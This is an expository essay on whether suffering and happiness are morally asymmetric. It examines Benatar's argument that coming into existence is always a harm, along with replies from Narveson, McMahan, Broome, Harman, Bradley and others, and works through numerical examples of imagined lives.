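# Is suffering bad in a way that happiness is not good? The claim that absent pain is good, and the evidence from imagined lives

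## What does it mean to say that suffering and happiness are asymmetric?

Suffering and happiness are asymmetric if they are not exact opposites in every respect. Symmetry would mean that if it is good to be spared a pain, it is bad to miss a pleasure, and that if there is reason not to create a miserable person, there is reason to create a happy one. Many philosophers think this symmetry, though natural to assume, fails somewhere, but they disagree about where.

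The most discussed claim of this kind comes from the philosopher David Benatar, author of *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) sets it out as four claims. The presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. Benatar calls this the basic asymmetry and argues from it that coming into existence is always a harm. The asymmetry is therefore a main support for anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong, or at least always harms them.

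### Good in what sense, and for whom?

Benatar's third line is the odd one because it describes a good that nobody enjoys. Part of the explanation is that "good" has two senses. A thing's intrinsic value is the value it has in itself, apart from what it leads to or what it is compared with. Its relative value is its value compared with a stated alternative. For example, an hour under anaesthetic in the dentist's chair is neither intrinsically good nor intrinsically bad, because the patient feels nothing. It is very good compared with an hour of drilling without anaesthetic, but poor compared with an hour on the beach. Benatar uses "good" in the relative sense, meaning that the absence of a person's pain is better than its presence would have been.

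Benatar's fourth line depends on the idea of deprivation, which is the lack of a good by somebody who exists and would have been better off with it. Woodard gives an example in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*. Ash loves chocolate, but one day something goes wrong with his sense of taste and the chocolate gives him no pleasure. Woodard distinguishes the absence of a good from the presence of a bad, so nothing bad has entered Ash's life, but the day is still worse for him than it would have been. A brother whom Ash's parents could have had but did not also gets no pleasure from chocolate. On Benatar's view that is not bad, because no brother exists to be deprived of it.

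A judgment is person-affecting if it is about what is better or worse for a particular person. For example, mending a broken step is better for the man who would have tripped on it. A judgment is impersonal if it is about what makes the world better or worse, whether or not it is better or worse for anyone. The two kinds of judgment usually agree, but they can differ when a choice determines who will exist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, describes a woman with a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a handicap. If she waits, she will have a different child, without the handicap. Suppose she does not wait, and her child's life is well worth living. He cannot complain that waiting would have been better for him, since he would never have existed. So if waiting would have been better, it seems it would have been better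 impersonally.

Some cases fall between the two. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) holds that coming into existence with a life worth living is good for the person, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. He calls this kind of value noncomparative.

### Narveson, McMahan and Broome on making new people

The basic asymmetry is about the value of absent pains and pleasures. The procreation asymmetry is the claim that people have strong moral reason not to create a miserable person, but little or no reason to create a happy one.

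The idea is older than Benatar's claim. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) answered a common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is a matter of promoting happiness. Critics said that if the theory is true, we must have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson replied that under utilitarianism, we have a moral reason to act only if the act would change the happiness of some particular person.

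Narveson imagined a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the Fervians' general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average rises, but no Fervian is any happier. Having a happy child raises the average in the same way. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and the child would have 2, the new average is (N + 2)/(N + 1), slightly above 1, but nobody has gained. The child is not happier than before, because he did not exist before. Narveson set aside indirect effects, such as the pleasure a child brings to his parents. He also compared the supposed duty to have happy children to promising. We ought to keep our promises, but it does not follow that we ought to make as many as we can.

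Narveson reached a different conclusion about misery, because people break a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody actually suffers. A couple who decide not to have a happy child leave no person whom they have failed to make happy, but a couple who knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease have produced a person whose suffering they could have prevented. So Narveson concluded that, for the child's sake, there can be a duty not to have a child but never a duty to have one. Half a century later Narveson had given up utilitarianism but still held that parents do not confer life on someone, because there is no "one" there to receive it.

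McMahan named this pair of judgments "the Asymmetry" in his 1981 essay. He wrote that the prospect of a life worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to create it. On a strict reading there is no such reason, while on a loose reading there is one, but it is weaker than the reason against creating a comparably bad life. In 2009 he made explicit that there is no general moral reason *not* to create a person whose life would be worth living. McMahan worked out that this requires the good things in a possible life to be able to cancel the bad things in it, without giving any reason of their own to create that life.

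The neutrality intuition, a close relative of the procreation asymmetry, is the judgment that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The name comes from the philosopher John Broome (2005), who in *Should We Value Population?* traced the idea to a slogan Narveson coined in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome had discussed it earlier, as "the basic intuition", in his half of Broome and Morton (1994), *The Value of a Person*. His example there is a couple who don't have a child because they decide their own lives will go slightly better without one. Few people think the couple act wrongly, and few think the good life the child would have had gave them any reason to have it, even one outweighed by their own interests.

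Broome shares the intuition of neutrality, though he ultimately rejects it as a thesis about goodness. It covers only a range of lives, since hardly anybody is neutral about adding a life full of suffering, and some people are not neutral about adding an extremely good one. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, points out that if this range has a lower limit but no upper limit, the result is again the procreation asymmetry. He adds that one can state the intuition in terms of either reasons or value. The difference matters because people disagree about how what is good relates to what one ought to do. A person could agree with Benatar about the value of absent pain and still hold that nobody has any duty in the matter.

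### Weight and impact

The remaining claims apply to existing people as well as new ones. Greater weight for suffering is the view that suffering counts for more than happiness of equal intensity and duration. Woodard quotes Karl Popper, who thought utilitarianism's greatest mistake was to treat suffering and happiness as morally symmetrical. Woodard also notes that the view makes sense only if we can measure an amount of pain without first judging how bad it is. Otherwise "equal amounts" just means "amounts that matter equally", and greater weight is false by definition.

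Psychologists have found that bad events affect people more than good ones do. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed evidence for this from everyday life, close relationships, learning and many other areas. People report more distress at losing $50 than joy at gaining $50. In one of the studies they reviewed, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. In another, lottery winners were no happier about a year later than people who had experienced no such event, while people paralysed in an accident were less happy. The reviewers admit that the size of a lottery win can't be objectively matched with that of a paralysing accident, and they put more trust in studies that compare events of equal size. Baumeister later said, in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good,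 despite the greater power of bad things*, that no genuine exception had turned up since the review.

Baumeister and colleagues use "stronger" to mean having a greater causal impact, and they say that many good events can overcome the effects of a single bad one. Their finding is about what events do to people, and it doesn't establish how much the resulting happiness and suffering matter.

### One possible life, counted three ways

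To see how the claims differ, suppose a couple could have a daughter, Mira, whose life would contain 10 units of happiness and 3 units of suffering, with the units matched for intensity and duration.

Suppose suffering counts double, and absent happiness is a loss even if nobody exists to miss it. Mira's life, with 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, is then worth 10 − (2 × 3) = 4. If the couple do not have her, the world is spared suffering that counts for 6 but loses happiness that counts for 10, so it is worse by 4. Someone who counts this way gives suffering greater weight but rejects the basic asymmetry, and will see some reason to have Mira if goodness gives reasons. The extra weight can still change whether a life counts as good overall. If Mira had 6 units of suffering instead of 3, her life would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, even though her happiness would still exceed her suffering.

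Now let equal amounts count equally, and let absent happiness be no loss unless somebody is deprived of it. For a person who already exists, a package of 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering is a gain of 7. For Mira the sum is different. If she never exists, she is spared 3 units of suffering, and the 10 units of missing happiness count for nothing against that. Her never existing is better by 3. Raise her happiness to 1,000 units and the answer is still 3. This is the basic asymmetry without any extra weight for suffering. (The tally is the simplest one possible, and whether it is legitimate is one of the things philosophers argue about.)

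McMahan's fuller version of the procreation asymmetry gives yet another answer when happiness and suffering have equal weight. Three units of happiness cancel the 3 units of suffering. The other 7 units of happiness give no reason to create Mira, and no suffering remains to count against creating her.

| Way of counting | Sum | Having Mira, compared with not having her |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts double; absent happiness is a loss | 10 − 6 | Better by 4 |
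| Equal weights; absent happiness is no loss | 0 − 3 | Worse by 3 |
| Equal weights; happiness cancels suffering but gives no reason to create | 3 − 3, with 7 left idle | No reason either way |

The psychological finding is about how many units of feeling an event produces, which has to be settled before any of these rows can be applied. It does not show which row is right. If losing $50 causes 2 units of distress and gaining $50 causes 1 unit of joy, then somebody who weighs units equally will still think the loss is the bigger event, because it involves more feeling. And if bad and good events had exactly the same impact, it would still be an open question whether a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness.

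### Imagined cases as evidence

No measurement can settle which row of the table is right, so philosophers turn to judgments about imagined cases. The method resembles a controlled comparison. Broome asks his readers to compare two worlds that are identical except that one contains an extra person, whose existence makes nobody else better or worse off. He concedes that this is implausible, since one would expect her existence to affect at least her parents. But he wants to know the value of adding one person, and any other difference between the worlds might influence the answer.

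Woodard does something similar for greater weight. He imagines worlds with a single inhabitant, Smith, who is at −10, −1, 1 or 10 on a scale of pain and pleasure. The steps from −10 to −1 and from 1 to 10 are both 9 units, and Woodard asks whether one matters more for Smith. He avoids asking what anyone should do for Smith, because people may then respond to the difference between harming and failing to help, which is a separate matter.

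People's reactions to such cases serve as data, and they can conflict. Narveson quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who compared a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million, all equally happy. Smart could not help preferring the second. Narveson did not deny that people have this preference, but he considered it a matter of taste rather than a moral preference.

Single judgments rarely prove an ethical principle, so philosophers look for one that accounts for a set of accepted judgments better than its rivals do. Accepting a principle for this reason is an inference to the best explanation. People reason the same way about everyday facts. Suppose a man notices that his neighbour's post is piling up, her car is gone and her curtains have been shut for days. He hasn't seen her leave, but he concludes that she is away because her absence explains all three observations.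 The rival story needs an unrelated cause for each, such as a postal mix-up, a car repair and a wish for darkness.

Benatar argues for the basic asymmetry by claiming that it best explains four common judgments, about duties, reasons, regret and distant places. The judgment about duties is the procreation asymmetry, so he uses the procreation asymmetry as evidence for the basic asymmetry. The argument would be circular if the two were the same claim. Because they are distinct, it could fail if the common judgments are mistaken or if some other principle explains them as well or better.

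### What depends on the answer

The couple thinking about Mira face the question of whether her happiness counts at all, and whether it can at least make up for her suffering. Most parents never make this calculation. Governments face a version of the same question, usually without noticing. Broome gives the example of safer roads, which save people who go on to have children, who have children in turn. The total well-being of these descendants is generally much greater than that of the people saved, but economists who value road safety leave it out. That is reasonable if adding happy people is neutral; otherwise it is a very large omission. The same issue arises with climate change, which will kill many people and also change how many people ever live.

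The asymmetry matters more as the number of possible people grows. Pummer (2016), in *Adding Happy People*, imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on lush, empty planets, without sacrifice or harm to anyone. He thinks it would be wrong not to push it. He also thinks humanity has about as much reason to bring trillions of happy lives into existence as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. On Benatar's view, the happiness of those people would give no reason to create any of them.

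## How does Benatar argue that never existing is always better?

Benatar first made this argument in the 1997 paper "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence", which already contained the four claims, a table comparing existence with never existing, and an analogy about two people, only one of whom falls ill. He developed the argument in the second chapter of *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he also answered people who would simply weigh a life's pleasures against its pains. He replied to critics at length in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) and *Still Better Never to Have Been* (published online in 2012 and in print in 2013). In *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with an opponent, the philosopher David Wasserman, he restated the claims in terms of harm and benefit instead of pain and pleasure, but the core of the argument has hardly changed since 1997.

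### The four claims and the table

Benatar applies his four claims to a possible person, X, in two scenarios. Each claim fills one cell of a table, and the cells are numbered here in his order.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

The fourth claim makes an exception for absent pleasures that deprive somebody, but if X never exists, nobody is deprived. In the argument, pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind. The philosopher David Spurrett thought the table needed an extra row for other values, such as the value of a human life. Benatar replied that relabelling the two rows "harm" and "benefit" is enough.

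Few people would dispute the column in which X exists. For the column in which X never exists, Benatar considers two alternatives that would treat pleasure and pain alike. One is to call the absence of pleasure "bad", but then we would have to regret, for X's sake, that X never came into existence, and he thinks there is nothing to regret. The other is to call the absence of pain merely "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". Benatar finds "not bad" too weak a description of avoiding the pains of existence. He also finds "not good" uninformative, because everyone agrees that a missing pleasure is not good and the open question is whether it is bad. Both replies depend on what people ordinarily think about those who never exist, so he relies on the four supporting judgments.

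### Reading across the rows

Benatar compares the cells across each row. In the pain row, existing brings something bad and never existing brings something good, so never existing has an advantage. In the pleasure row, existing brings something good, but Benatar says X's pleasures would be an advantage of existing only if their absence were bad, and he holds that it is not. Since existing has no advantage over never existing, he concludes that never existing is better and that coming into existence is a harm.

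The conclusion follows quickly from what the labels mean. In the right-hand column, "good" and "not bad" are both relative, and "not bad" means not worse than the pleasure would have been. Benatar grants in his 2012 reply that both absences are neutral in themselves, so the asymmetry lies entirely in how they compare with what X would have felt. Muusavi's *How not to reject Benatar's asymmetry argument*, a dissertation in Benatar's defence, makes this explicit by rewording the fourth claim to say that the absence of a benefit is not worse than its presence unless the absence deprives somebody. Anyone who accepts that wording already accepts that X's pleasures are no advantage over never existing.

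Many readers object here, because "good" sounds better than "not bad". Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, grants Benatar's premises for the sake of argument and still finds it unclear why pleasure, which is good, is no advantage over its absence, which is merely not bad. Benatar answers that the objection confuses two kinds of absence. When Ash's chocolate gave him no pleasure, he was in a neutral state when he could have been in a pleasant one, and that was worse for him. The brother his parents never had is in no state at all, not even a neutral one, so Benatar thinks there is nothing for the pleasure to be better than.

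This answer rests on a view about why pleasure matters. Benatar distinguishes the claim that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure from the claim that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first. To argue against the second, he invents "shmersons", who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears if they existed. No shmersons exist, and the practice means nothing to existing people. Benatar thinks it would be bizarre to say that the world is worse for lacking this pleasure. He argues that happiness is valuable because it makes people's lives go better, and that valuing people because they add happiness treats them as vessels for it. The example may make his view seem more plausible than it is, since a silly pleasure is easy to do without. Smart, who preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million,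 would presumably say that the world is slightly worse without the shmersons.

Benatar also gives a second argument, which compares the cells diagonally. Existing and never existing each have something good about them, since people who exist enjoy their pleasures and never existing avoids pain. But only existing also has something bad about it, so he concludes that never existing is preferable overall. This argument needs the fourth claim as much as the first one does. Without it, a critic could reply that a very large good together with a small bad may be better than a small good alone.

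### Whose interests count

Benatar judges absent pain to be good by reference to the interests of the person who would have existed, which makes the judgment person-affecting in a loose sense. He does not claim that those who never exist are literally better off, and he grants that the phrase "the never-existent" refers to nobody. The table therefore does not describe benefits to a nonexistent person, although it looks as if it does.

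Suppose a woman has had a painful disease since birth, and her parents could have avoided her pain only by not having her. Benatar says that the absence of her pain would have been good, judged by her interests, even though she would not have existed. On his view, the same is true if a couple decides not to have a child. Nobody knows who the child would have been, but avoiding its pain is still good, judged by the interests it would have had. Yoshizawa reports that Benatar later described the judgment as referring to the interests of a person who exists in only one of two possible worlds.

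Some philosophers argue that nobody can be worse off for having come into existence, because never existing is not a condition that a person can be in. Benatar offers two replies. The first is that an event can harm a person without making him worse off, so long as it is bad for him and the alternative would not have been bad. The second comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who pointed out that a man who says he would be better off dead need not expect to be happier afterwards. He may mean only that he prefers not to go on living. In the same way, to say that existence harmed somebody is to say that never existing would have been preferable. Critics have asked why the interests of a merely possible person should make absent pain good without making absent pleasure bad. Benatar answers that his claim is about values, and that logic alone does not rule out either view.

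### The Lucky Child

Boonin's 2012 paper *Better to Be* describes a case in which Benatar's verdict is hard to accept. The Lucky Couple know that if they conceive a child, its life will contain 1,000,000 units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. Boonin expects most people to say that conceiving the Lucky Child would not harm it. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise be, and a life with far more pleasure than pain is not worse than having neither.

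Benatar thinks that subtracting the pain from the pleasure, which compares the two cells in the left-hand column, at best tells us how good the child's life is once it has one. To find out whether it was better to start the life, we have to compare the two columns. The absence of 100 units of pain is better than their presence, but the absence of 1,000,000 units of pleasure is not worse than their presence. So existence has a disadvantage and no advantage for the child, and the Lucky Couple harm the child by conceiving it. Benatar says the child may be lucky compared with other children, but it would still have been better off never existing.

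His distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing supports this way of reading the table. Most people think a life without a limb is well worth continuing, yet many of them also think it better not to create somebody who will lack a limb. Benatar takes this to show that we apply a stricter standard to starting lives than to continuing them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who say this may be imagining that the parents have a different child with all its limbs, when the relevant alternative is no child at all. The distinction also lets Benatar deny that he is recommending suicide, since people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, and death can be bad for them.

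### Why not score absent pleasure as zero?

The usual response to the Lucky Child is to put numbers in all four cells. If absent pain and absent pleasure both score zero, never existing is worth 0 and existing is worth 999,900, which supports the ordinary verdict that existing is better. Benatar replies that this gives no positive value to the absence of pain and so simply rejects his third claim.

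A more careful version keeps the third claim. In 2006 Benatar discussed a proposal on which the absence of pain is as good as the pain would have been bad, while the absence of pleasure, being neither good nor bad, scores zero. For the Lucky Child, the sums are:

- Existing: 1,000,000 − 100 = 999,900
- Never existing: 100 + 0 = 100

Existing is better by 999,800. In general, if a life contains P units of pleasure and N units of pain, existing is worth P − N and never existing is worth N, so existing is better whenever P is more than twice N. A child with 150 units of pleasure and 100 of pain would get 50 for existing and 100 for never existing, so never existing would be better. Mira, with 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, would get 7 for existing and 3 for never existing. The difference is 4, the same as when her suffering counted double, because this scoring counts each unit of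 pain twice, as a loss if she exists and as a gain if she doesn't.

On this scoring, whether existence is a harm depends on the amounts of pleasure and pain. Benatar rejects the scoring because giving the pleasure 1,000,000 and its absence 0 implies that the pleasure is better than its absence, which his fourth claim denies. If "not worse" had to be a number, the absent pleasure would need to score at least 1,000,000 in the Lucky Child's case and at least 10 in Mira's, although both cases involve only an absence. Benatar does not propose such scores. He says that the question of which values are correct is the wrong one to ask, since the table shows which alternative is better, not by how much.

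The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objected that nobody can know whether existence is a net harm without knowing how large the goods and bads are. Benatar replied that their size makes no difference. If pleasure is never an advantage over never existing, a billion units of it are no more of an advantage than ten, and if pain is always a disadvantage, one unit is enough to make existence a net harm. His reply follows from the labels but gives no independent reason to accept them. People who write a zero in the fourth cell disagree because they think pleasure is better than its absence even when the absence deprives nobody. The Lucky Child is their best illustration.

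### Sick and Healthy

Benatar says the best way to see what is wrong with scoring absent pleasure as zero is to apply the same scoring to two people who both exist. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, who would be worse off without it, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who does not need it. Sick stands for existing and Healthy for never existing, while illness stands for pain and quick recovery for pleasure.

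Now suppose that Sick suffers 100 units from his illnesses, and that his quick recoveries save him from another 1,000. Under the rejected scoring, Sick gets 1,000 − 100 = 900, while Healthy gets 100 for the absence of illness and 0 for the absence of quick recovery. This implies that it would be better to be Sick, which is absurd because Healthy is never ill. Benatar concludes that the scoring must also be wrong for comparing existence with never existing.

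Sick's gift for quick recovery is good only because it shortens his illnesses, whereas pleasure is good in itself. People who are never ill don't envy a quick recovery, but people want pleasure for its own sake, whether or not they have any pain to make up for. Benatar anticipated this objection in 2006. He argued that whenever an existing person lacks something good in itself, we can say that the lack deprives them. An analogy between two existing people can therefore include an absence that deprives nobody only if the missing good is useful solely as a means to something else.

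That explains why the analogy has to be imperfect, but the difficulty remains. Although the example of Sick and Healthy shows that something can be good for the person who has it without being an advantage over somebody who lacks it, it doesn't show that pleasure is this kind of good when the alternative is never existing.

Benatar wrote in the book that readers can take the analogy as an illustration of how, once they accept the asymmetry, the good things in X's life are not an advantage. They need not take it as proof that absent pleasure is not bad. In 2012 he repeated this to the philosopher Skott Brill, who had treated the analogy as a necessary part of the argument. Benatar said it is at most a further argument, so even a successful attack on it would not refute the asymmetry. But the case against the zero scoring then depends on the fourth claim being right.

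### How much harm?

Benatar accepts the argument's most extreme consequence, that it would be better never to have lived even a life of utter bliss spoiled only by the pain of a single pin-prick. He tries to make this easier to accept by separating whether existence is a harm from how great a harm it is. A pin-prick is a harm, though a tiny one, and the person would have avoided it by never existing. Similarly, if Sick has just one headache in his life, it is still better to be Healthy, though not by much.

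Benatar says that a life with good things in it and nothing bad, not even a pin-prick, would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. This means that a painless life with 1,000,000 units of pleasure is no better than no life. Brown, a critic, thinks this indifference also leads to dubious verdicts in other comparisons. Benatar's claim that existence is always a harm therefore holds only for lives that contain some pain, though hardly anybody would deny that every actual life does.

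It is less clear how to measure the harm. In the 1997 paper Benatar wrote that the more the good in a life outweighs the bad, the smaller the disadvantage of existing. That fits the ordinary thought that Mira's happiness partly makes up for her suffering. But it is hard to reconcile with the table, where pleasure never counts in favour of existing. If pleasure can shrink the disadvantage, it seems to affect the comparison. In the book Benatar says only that the table isn't a guide to how bad existence is, and that the harm varies from person to person. The tally that made Mira's nonexistence better by exactly 3 is therefore more precise than anything he claims.

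Benatar leaves the size of the harm to a separate argument, that even the best lives are much worse than people think. He says the asymmetry is not enough to establish anti-natalism without it. Magnusson (2016), reviewing *Debating Procreation*, describes the conclusion as a prima facie reason against having children, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. Benatar himself says that if all lives were like the one with the pin-prick, the benefits to other people, including the parents, would easily outweigh the harm to the child. So a couple could accept every cell of the table and still, as far as this argument goes, be justified in having a very fortunate child, provided they did not claim to be doing it for the child's sake.

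## Can the absence of pain be good if nobody exists to enjoy it?

Benatar's argument requires that when a person never exists, the absence of her pain is good and the absence of her pleasure is not bad. Many of his critics think nobody can consistently hold both claims. Some suspect that "good" changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Others think that any reason to accept the claim about pain is an equally good reason to reject the claim about pleasure, or that the two claims together contradict what "good" and "better" mean.

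### Good for the world or good for the person?

Harman (2009) reviewed Benatar's book in *Critical Study* and reconstructed his argument using a principle about harm. An act harms someone by causing an experience only if the experience is worse for her than the alternative, and benefits her only if it is better. A dentist whose drill slips harms his patient, because she would otherwise have sat there without the pain.

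On this principle, Mira's parents harm her by causing her 3 units of suffering only if the absence of that suffering would have been better *for Mira*. But Harman thinks the plausible version of Benatar's third claim is impersonal: it is good for the world if the suffering doesn't occur. If she is right, the argument is appealing because of this impersonal claim, but its conclusion depends on a claim about what is better for the person.

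Harman also argues that the impersonal claim would not be enough by itself. The world with Mira contains something good and something bad, while the world without her contains one good thing, the absence of her suffering. Nobody can tell which world is better without comparing the amounts of good and bad, and Benatar denies that the amounts matter. Even if the world were better without Mira, it would not follow that her parents had harmed her.

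Benatar replies that he judges absent pain by the interests of the person who would have felt it, and that he never meant the impersonal claim. That answers the charge that "good" changes its meaning, as long as this loose sense of "good for" can support claims about harm.

Harman's other objection applies whether the claim is about what is good impersonally or what is good for the person who might have existed. The absence of suffering is presumably good because the suffering would have been bad. By the same reasoning, the absence of happiness should be bad, because the happiness would have been good. Harman concludes that the third claim is false, and she thinks it appeals to us because we have much stronger reasons against causing suffering than for causing happiness.

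### The headache and the concert

Magnusson later raised the same objection to Benatar's loose sense of "good for". An example from Lohmar's forthcoming paper, *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, illustrates the objection. A woman doesn't exist, but if she did, she would suffer a horrible headache and enjoy a great concert. Judged by the interests she would have had, avoiding the headache is good. But she would also have had an interest in the concert, so by the same standard, missing it seems bad. Anyone who finds it strange to regret the missed concert for her sake should find it just as strange to be relieved for her sake that she avoids the headache.

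Muusavi defends Benatar against Magnusson by relying on Benatar's reply that his claim is about values, not logic. The symmetrical view may be coherent and still be false.

This is a good reply to anyone who says the asymmetry contradicts itself. A doctor can consistently hold that she must respect a patient's refusal of treatment but need not meet his demand for it. But if the patient asks why she treats the two wishes differently, "it's a matter of values" is not much of an answer. The critics are asking Benatar the same question. In an abstract published in 2009, McMahan called it *ad hoc* to claim that good and bad states have value in different ways.

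Lohmar looked for the missing reason in the idea of a person's interests. Benatar's judgment might refer to people who actually exist or to merely possible people, and it might use the interests they actually have or those they would have in the imagined situation. Lohmar tried all four combinations:

- **Actual people, and the interests they would have if they had never existed.** They would have had no interests, so neither absent pain nor absent pleasure is good or bad for them.
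- **Actual people and their actual interests.** A woman whose life is miserable can say that it would have been better for her never to have existed. But a man whose life is happy can say that it would have been worse for him.
- **Merely possible people, with interests that they have now.** Something that doesn't exist has no interests, and Benatar himself calls this reading absurd. If it did make sense, missing a pleasure would be as bad for these people as avoiding a pain is good.
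- **Merely possible people, and the interests they would have if they existed.** This is the reading on which the woman avoids her headache and misses her concert.

Since every combination treats pain and pleasure alike, Lohmar thinks Benatar can only say that the asymmetry is a brute fact with no further explanation. Benatar rejected this kind of answer from McMahan about the procreation asymmetry, and Lohmar holds him to the same standard. Benatar had objected that it can't "simply and inexplicably" be the case that we have a duty not to create suffering people but none to create happy ones.

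The philosopher Tim Bayne raised a similar complaint, and Yoshizawa quotes Benatar's response that all explanations end somewhere and that his ends deeper than Bayne's. That response is fair if the basic asymmetry does explain a range of other judgments, but it means that the reply about values and logic adds no support of its own. Yoshizawa's second paper, *Reconstructing David Benatar's Asymmetry Argument* (2022), pointed out that this explanatory power is the only positive support Benatar offers, and that the rest of his case shows only that the asymmetry is consistent and intelligible.

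### Bradley's two definitions of "good"

Some philosophers doubt that Benatar's view is even consistent. In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) argued that Benatar's treatment of pleasure conflicts with the meanings of "good" and "better". For simplicity, Bradley supposed that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. Benatar says that Mira's pleasure would be good, but not better than the absence of pleasure if she never exists. Bradley tested this against the two standard ways of defining "good" in terms of "better".

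The first definition, from Albert Brogan and G. H. von Wright, is that a state of affairs is good if and only if it is better than its negation. So if it is good that Mira feels pleasure, her pleasure is better than its absence, which Benatar denies.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected this definition. On theirs, a state of affairs is good if it is better than some state that is indifferent. They also said that two states have the same value when neither is better than the other. Bradley derives the contradiction as follows:

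1. The absence of Mira's pleasure is not better than her pleasure, which nobody disputes.
2. Her pleasure is not better than its absence if she never exists, which is Benatar's view.
3. Neither is better than the other, so they have the same value.
4. The absence is not good. Since her pleasure has the same value, it isn't good either, which contradicts the claim that pleasure is good.

Benatar could try to block the third step by saying that Mira's absent pleasure has no value at all, not even zero. He does say that the absent pleasures of people who never exist are not states of anybody. But the same is true of their absent pains, so if this deprives absent pleasure of value, it also deprives absent pain of value, and then absent pain can't be better than pain. Benatar also later wrote that absent pleasure is neutral in itself, which makes it the sort of indifferent state that Chisholm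 and Sosa used to define "good".

The other way to block the step is to say that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Bradley notes that Benatar doesn't mention incomparability, and Bradley sees no reason why pain should be comparable with its absence if pleasure isn't comparable with its own. He also argues that if absent pleasure is comparable with absent pain, absent pain with pain, and pain with pleasure, then absent pleasure must be comparable with pleasure.

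This last argument is weaker than the others, because two things can each be comparable to a third without being comparable to each other. A career in music and a career in law may both be better than a job somebody hates, even though neither is better than the other and they aren't exactly equal.

### What Benatar can say about "good"

Benatar holds that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, but not that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He can use this distinction to resist the first definition.

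"Mira feels pleasure" can be false because Mira exists and feels none, or because she doesn't exist. Benatar can therefore say that calling her pleasure good means it is better than its absence when she exists, and implies nothing about the case in which she doesn't. This narrows the Brogan and von Wright definition and partly meets Bradley's demand that Benatar replace the definitions he rejects.

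However, the distinction works the same way for pain. It is bad for sentient beings to have pain, but that implies nothing about the case in which Mira does not exist. Someone who reads "good" and "bad" this way has no reason yet to call the absence of her pain good. Benatar is right that we can add his other claims if we accept his sense of "intrinsically good", but accepting that sense doesn't commit us to them.

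Benatar first drew the distinction in reply to Skott Brill, who thought that the example of Sick and Healthy violates the logic of intrinsic value. According to Brill, the presence of something good in itself is always good, so its absence is neutral in itself but bad by comparison. Brill thought it reasonable to assume that this also holds for people who never exist, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Sick's quick recovery is different because it is good only as a means to health. Brill thought that when nobody exists to feel pleasure, Benatar treats it as if it were good only as a means.

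The two men disagree about little. According to Benatar, they agree on the value each of the four cells has in itself and on how pain compares with its absence.

| | Value in itself | Compared with the other cell in its row: Benatar | Compared with the other cell in its row: Brill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, if X exists | Bad | Worse | Worse |
| Absent pain, if X never exists | Neutral | Better | Better |
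| Pleasure, if X exists | Good | Not better | Better |
| Absent pleasure, if X never exists | Neutral | Not worse | Worse |

The column of values in themselves is symmetrical. In the pain row, the comparison follows from those values because something neutral is better than something bad. In the pleasure row, the same reasoning would make pleasure better than its absence, but Benatar rejects that conclusion. Lohmar compares the usual reasoning to subtracting two women's heights to work out how much taller one is than the other. For Mira's suffering, Benatar can subtract −3 from 0 and find that never existing is better by 3, but he can't subtract 0 from 10 to find that existing is better by 10 for her happiness.

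Brill also accused Benatar of choosing the analogy by elimination, and being the only candidate left doesn't make an analogy a good one.

Benatar replied that he has a positive reason. He argued that absent pleasures are not worse than pleasures if they deprive nobody, and that Healthy's inability to recover quickly doesn't deprive him of anything either, so the two cases are alike in the way that matters. But Healthy loses nothing because he already has the health that a quick recovery would restore, whereas a person who never exists doesn't already have what pleasure would provide. Also, a quick recovery can at most undo the harm of an illness, so it can never leave Sick better off than somebody who is never ill, while pleasure can do more than make up for pain.

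### Three lives that won't line up

Brown found another problem, which doesn't depend on any definition of "good". Lohmar explains it using example lives, which can be given numbers for illustration. Life A has 1 unit of pleasure and no pain. Life B has 1,000 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain.

On Benatar's view, never existing is better than B, because B contains some pain. B is better than A, because both are lives and we can compare them in the ordinary way, B's 999 against A's 1. "Better than" is normally transitive, so if Ann is a better swimmer than Beth and Beth is better than Carol, Ann is better than Carol. Never existing should therefore be better than A. But Benatar says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life that, like A, contains only good things.

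The same problem arises with equality. If B's unit of pain is removed, both lives are painless. Benatar's indifference then makes each as good as never existing, yet the life with 1,000 units of pleasure is plainly better than the life with 1.

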